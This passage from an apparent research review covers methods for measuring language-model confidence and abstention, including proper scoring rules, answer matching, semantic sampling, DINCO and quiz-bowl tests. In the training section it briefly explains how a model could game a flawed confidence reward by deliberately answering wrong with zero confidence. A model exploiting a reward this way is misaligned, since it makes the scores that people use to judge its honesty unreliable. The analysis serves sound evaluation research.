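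A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions without options. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. This agrees with Kim and Jung's finding that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty.

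Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. Each model answered every question, and a program kept an answer only if its P(True), rescaled using graded answers, exceeded the threshold. The table compares this with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" instruction.

| Threshold | Answered, model decides (%) | Correct when answered (%) | Answered, program decides (%) | Correct when answered (%) |
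|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 82 | 46 | 71 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 84 | 17 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 81 | 4 | 89 |

As the threshold rose, the program answered fewer questions and was more accurate on those it answered, while the models' own decisions hardly changed. The program had a clear advantage in score only at 0.5, and it depended on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon rescaled P(True) on one trivia set and applied the same rescaling to a harder one, the program scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question.

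These results favor asking a model for probabilities and applying the scoring rule afterward. The score then doesn't depend on whether the model can turn its confidence into the right decision. But a proper rule can encourage honest reports only if it affects the model's answers, so researchers have also used such rules in training.

### Training with a proper rule

Penalties and probability scoring turn out to be closely related. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the threshold rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and abstaining earns zero. Suppose a model states confidence *q* in its answer and we count it as answering at every threshold below *q*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives *q* − *q*²/2 if the answer is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these scores gives

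Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the ordinary score for correctness minus the squared error in confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this reward by averaging over thresholds in a similar way.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating *p* as its confidence. Without the correctness term, it could choose a clearly wrong option, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score.

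Some proper scoring rules, when added to a reward for correctness, still let a model gain by deliberately answering wrong. The logarithmic rule scores a report by the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a model honestly states 30% confidence in its best answer, its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, whereas a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. With the squared error, or Brier score, the honest 30% answer earns an average of 0.09. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the Brier score, which is bounded, in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

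In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with the combined reward. This improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding only right answers often made calibration worse. The result is more encouraging than those from stating penalties in a prompt, because training repeatedly adjusts the model in response to its score.

Training a model to state confidence can still fail. Moon used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to state its rescaled P(True) as a percentage. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. This improved their Brier scores because the original model was so overconfident, but a constant 29% can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A Qwen model trained the same way learned to use 14 different values. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports earn the best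 expected score, but the model still needs information about which answers are likely to be right.

### Answers missing from the list

Under a proper rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually assigns, but on a multiple-choice question those probabilities cover only the listed options. In the earlier renormalization example, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the four listed answers 0.60 in total when it saw no options. If the list gives no information except that it contains the right answer, the model's best report under the quadratic rule is 0.50 for the right answer and 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08 for the others.

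A second model might give the listed answers only a tenth of its probability, in the same proportions. Without options, it gives the right answer 0.05 and unlisted answers 0.90. Once it sees the options, it should also report 0.50, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08. Both models' reports are honest and earn the same score, even though the first model was six times as confident in the right answer before it saw the list.

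## How can confidence be measured on open-ended answers?

To measure a model's confidence without answer options, researchers need other ways to decide whether a freely worded answer is right and to assign it a probability.

### Grading by answer matching

Answer matching deals with the first problem. The tested model receives only the question and responds in its own words. A second language model then receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and classifies whether the response matches the reference. Matching is usually easier than answering the question, because the matcher often only has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit.

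Chandak and colleagues tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions that also has a multiple-choice version. A program can check free-form answers to these questions by fixed rules, so they could compare other ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B against this ground truth.

They didn't use the simple percentage of matching verdicts, because a grader that approves everything scores well on it when most answers are right. Scott's π corrects for agreement expected by chance:

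π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is *r*² + (1 − *r*)², where *r* is the average share of answers that the two graders mark as right. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in its own words and 80 right when given options, and the verdicts match across the two formats on 66 questions. Then *r* is 0.65, expected agreement is 0.545, and π = (0.66 − 0.545) / 0.455 = 0.25.

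| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, with the list hidden | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the ground truth differed, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free answer. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model could answer. A format can therefore estimate a model's average accuracy well and still be a poor basis for testing the model's confidence in individual answers.

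Answer matching also worked on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are in ordinary language. Recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. But many of the original questions were too vague without their options. Some ask which of the following is correct, and others don't specify how much detail the answer needs. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and its key lists six of them. "A nucleus and mitochondria" is a reasonable reply, but the matcher's instructions require an answer to cover everything in the key.

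An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions. Human graders then checked a sample of 800 and accepted the 493 that they judged specific enough and to have a single answer. They accepted 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Law, psychology and history lost many questions, so the open-ended test also covers a different mix of subjects.

Answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they saw options. On a question about an expanding gas, Gemma 3 27B wrongly calculated an entropy change of 2.88 J/K. When it had options, it then picked the closest one, 3.2, which was also wrong. Without options, it stopped after the calculation. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a wrong response by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

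### Agreement among repeated answers

Answer matching determines whether an answer is right, but confidence has to be measured separately. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures it by asking a model the same question many times. A judge model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in a group is used as the confidence. The paper calls the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE.

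There are two versions. Sem₁ finds the most common answer in a set of samples and reports its share of that set. Sem₂ uses half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share.

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With ten samples, Sem₁ averages about 65%, because it is the share of whichever answer happens to be ahead. Sem₂ is the share of that same answer in ten new samples, and it averages about 55%, because the first ten sometimes favor the less common answer. Sem₁ therefore overestimates the 60% on average, and Sem₂ underestimates it, although Sem₂ does give the right average frequency for the chosen answers. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows.

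The researchers drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, along with the ECE of the models' stated confidence.

| Model | Correct (%) | Stated confidence, ECE | Sem₁-ECE | Sem₂-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
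| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

Across SimpleQA and two other question sets, Sem₂ had the lowest ECE of the three measures in 12 of 15 cases. Its advantage over stated confidence may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident. Its small advantage over Sem₁ isn't good evidence that it measures confidence better, because these models are overconfident and an estimate that is too low tends to reduce their ECE. According to the paper's own theory, there are questions on which Sem₂ has the lower ECE but is further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

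A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose one model names Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award in 48 of 50 samples. Another names Hinton 20 times, Yann LeCun 15 times and Michio Sugeno, the real winner, 15 times. Both models' most common answer is Hinton, which is wrong, but the first model's confidence is 96% and the second's is 40%. A test with graded answers would reveal the first model's mistake, but a user who sees only the agreement has no warning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer.

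Claude's average agreement on SimpleQA was 83.5%, while its accuracy was 48.2%. The gap of 35.3 points equals its Sem₁-ECE, so the calibration error is almost entirely overconfidence. Its stated confidence was more cautious and had a lower ECE. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the five models got only 5% to 21% right, and their Sem₂-ECE ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Agreement is therefore not well calibrated on every kind of question, though it was on the long scientific answers that Müller and colleagues studied.

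The judge can also group answers incorrectly. If all 50 answers name the same person but the judge puts the 20 that give a fuller version of the name in a separate group, measured confidence falls from 100% to 60%. Measured confidence will be too high if the judge groups together answers that name two different people with similar names.

### Rivals that the model writes itself

A model that always gives the same answer may still rate other answers as plausible when they are shown to it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use this in DINCO, their method of correcting for suggestibility. After the model answers a question, a program collects rival answers from the model's other likely replies, or asks the model to list candidates if token probabilities aren't available. The model then rates each answer in a separate prompt, because if it were shown them together it could simply make the ratings add up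 to 100%.

DINCO then divides the model's confidence in its own answer by a total:

Normalized confidence = *f*₀ / max(1, *f*₀ + sum over rivals of *f*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ)

Here *f*₀ is the confidence in the model's own answer and *f*ᵢ the confidence in rival *i*. The weight *u*ᵢ prevents double counting, so two wordings of the same rival count as half each. The weight *d*ᵢ is close to zero if rival *i* doesn't contradict the model's answer. A small separate model estimates both weights by judging whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Removing the weights raised the ECE of Qwen3-8B's normalized confidence on trivia questions from 0.171 to 0.358.

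Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 in Hinton, 0.60 in LeCun and 0.50 in Sugeno, and all the weights are 1. The total is 2.00, so confidence in Hinton falls to 0.90 / 2.00 = 0.45. DINCO then averages this with the agreement among repeated answers. If four of five sampled answers are Hinton, the final confidence is (0.45 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.625.

The rivals compete with the answer as distractors would, but they can be written without knowing the right answer, and the model isn't told that one of the candidates is right. The 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that none of them is. If a model gives its own answer 0.20 and its rivals 0.10 in total, ordinary renormalization would raise the answer to 0.67, while DINCO leaves it at 0.20. Self-written rivals can therefore lower the model's original confidence but never raise it.

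The table compares DINCO with other measures on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, less 86 that Gemini refused to answer.

| Measure | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
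| Normalized confidence alone | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

Here, DINCO mainly improves the scale of the confidence scores. It ranked answers no better than the probability of the answer's text did, and it ranked GPT-4.1's answers much worse without access to token probabilities. On trivia questions, DINCO with ten calls to Qwen3-8B outperformed agreement among 100 samples, although its ten calls used 32% more computation than ten ordinary samples.

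Averaging in the agreement doesn't always help. For Qwen3-1.7B on trivia, normalized confidence alone had an ECE of 0.084, while the full DINCO score had an ECE of 0.177. The method also can't correct a wrong answer when the model gives high confidence to it and little to the alternatives. If a model wrongly gives Hinton 0.95 and every other answer close to 0, the total stays close to 1 and the normalized confidence stays close to 0.95.

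### Clues that grow easier

Confidence can also show in when a test taker decides to answer. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) uses 243 trivia questions, each with at least five sentences of clues that go from hard to easy. A player can interrupt, or "buzz", at any point. In the competition, a right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost five. Waiting makes an answer more likely to be right but gives the opponent time to buzz first.

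The researchers held 93 matches between 17 teams of experienced trivia players and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B). GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers considerably more often than the human teams. Most teams knew less than the best models for much of each question, but they usually had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes. When a clue in a question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Zora Neale Hurston's hometown, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly named Walker.

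To separate confidence from knowledge, Sung and colleagues also asked 15 players to guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, players would buzz more than half of the time on most questions, while the models would buzz less than 45% of the time. More clues made the players more willing to buzz on right answers but made the models less willing.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. Question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and revised clues that let it answer too early, while keeping the questions answerable for people. This alone can make a model look overconfident. The researchers also used older, easier questions to set the confidence level at which each model buzzed, so some early mistakes may reflect a poor threshold. All three models are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence about current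 ones.

GRACE also has its own score, CalScore, which is lower for better performance:

CalScore = 1 − *r*[average over clues of (1 − *h*) × *g* × *c*]

At each clue, *c* is the model's confidence, *g* is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and *h* is the share of human buzzes so far that were correct. The function *r* rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Mistakes lower the score most when people are least able to notice them. A wrong guess with 90% confidence contributes −0.90 if no human has yet buzzed correctly, but only −0.18 if *h* has reached 0.80.

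CalScore, however, isn't a proper scoring rule, because overstating confidence can raise the expected score. If a guess has a 60% chance of being right, the expected value of *g* × *c* is 0.20 × *c*, so reporting an honest 0.60 scores 0.12 on average, while reporting 1.00 scores 0.20. The record of who buzzed and when is therefore better evidence about confidence than the score.

### How a 5% grading error changes calibration

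The best argument for keeping multiple choice is that grading free answers adds errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a quarter of its answers at each of four confidence levels. The table shows its measured accuracy under each of three kinds of 5% grading error.

| Confidence and true accuracy | 5% of all grades reversed | 5% of right answers rejected | 5% of wrong answers accepted |
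|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.20 | 0.230 | 0.190 | 0.240 |
| **Measured ECE** | **0.026** | **0.031** | **0.019** |

The true ECE is zero in every case. Grading errors can also hide real miscalibration. If a model is right 85% of the time but always reports 80% confidence, a grader that rejects 5% of its right answers will measure an accuracy of 80.75%, and the model will look almost perfectly calibrated.

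Grading errors also lower AUROC, especially when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and reports 100% confidence in those answers and 0% in the rest, has an AUROC of 1. If the grader reverses 5% of the grades in each group, the AUROC drops to 0.95. Random confidence would still have an AUROC of 0.50, so grading errors make good and bad confidence measures look more alike.

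Ilia and Aziz (2026) observed this effect in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, where they compared seven confidence measures on human-graded answers, then replaced the human grades with automatic ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, stated confidence was the best measure, with an AUROC of 0.92. Even with the better automatic graders, its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11. Poor graders could also make a weak measure look excellent if their mistakes happened to correlate with its confidence scores. In one case, they raised the worst measure's AUROC, originally 0.67, by an average of 0.29. These figures are rough because each combination of model and question set had only 100 answers. Of the 61 papers they found that used automatic grading, only 14 had checked it against human grading.

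Grading errors can reverse a conclusion about calibration. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) adjusted models' stated confidence using grades from exact text matching, then tested the adjustments on 141 new answers. The adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 when the answers were graded by exact matching, but worsened it by 0.103 when they were graded by humans. Exact matching had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, so using its grades gave a better score to whichever set of confidence ratings was lower, the original or the adjusted.

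For example, the model gave one correct answer a confidence of 1.00, which the adjustment lowered to 0.72. Exact matching marked the answer wrong, so the squared error was 1.00 before the adjustment and 0.52 after it. With the correct grade, the errors are 0 and 0.08. The grading mistake therefore shifted the comparison by 0.56 in the adjustment's favor, twice the gap between the two confidences. Grading mistakes don't affect the comparison when the adjustment leaves the confidence unchanged. When Feng and colleagues repeated the study with new questions, the adjustments were worse by only 0.017 under human grades, a difference that could be due to chance.

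Language models grade answers better than exact matching does, but they still depend on the reference answers. In the same study, a judge that saw only the reference answers scored right answers about 0.20 too low on average. Giving the judge independently retrieved facts reduced this shortfall to 0.08. Chandak and colleagues found near-perfect agreement, but they had removed questions with several right answers and asked people to compare each reply with the reference. Feng and colleagues' graders looked up the facts, so they could also accept right answers missing from the reference list.

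Multiple choice avoids errors in matching answers to a reference, though the answer key can still be wrong. It is also useful for large comparisons that researchers can check in another format. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare calibration across more than 100 languages, then confirmed with open-ended questions that models were worse calibrated outside English.

Before relying on a difference in expected calibration error (ECE) as small as 0.02 between two models' free answers, researchers should grade a sample by hand and check whether the automatic grader's errors depend on the models' confidence.

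| Format | What it reveals | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Confidence in an option relative to the others on the list | One answer per question and automatic grading | The options help the model find the answer |
| Answer matching | Whether the model can produce the answer; confidence needs a separate measure | One answer and a short comparison, with a total cost similar to multiple choice | Vague questions and incomplete references |
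| Semantic sampling | How consistently the model gives an answer | Many answers per question (50 in the Sem-ECE study), plus grouping and grading | A repeated error looks certain |
| Self-generated rivals | Whether the model also believes answers that contradict its own | About a third more computation than the same number of samples | A firm misconception has no strong rivals |
| Clues that grow easier | When the model is sure enough to answer, compared with people | Expert question writers and live matches | The result depends on the clues and the threshold for answering |
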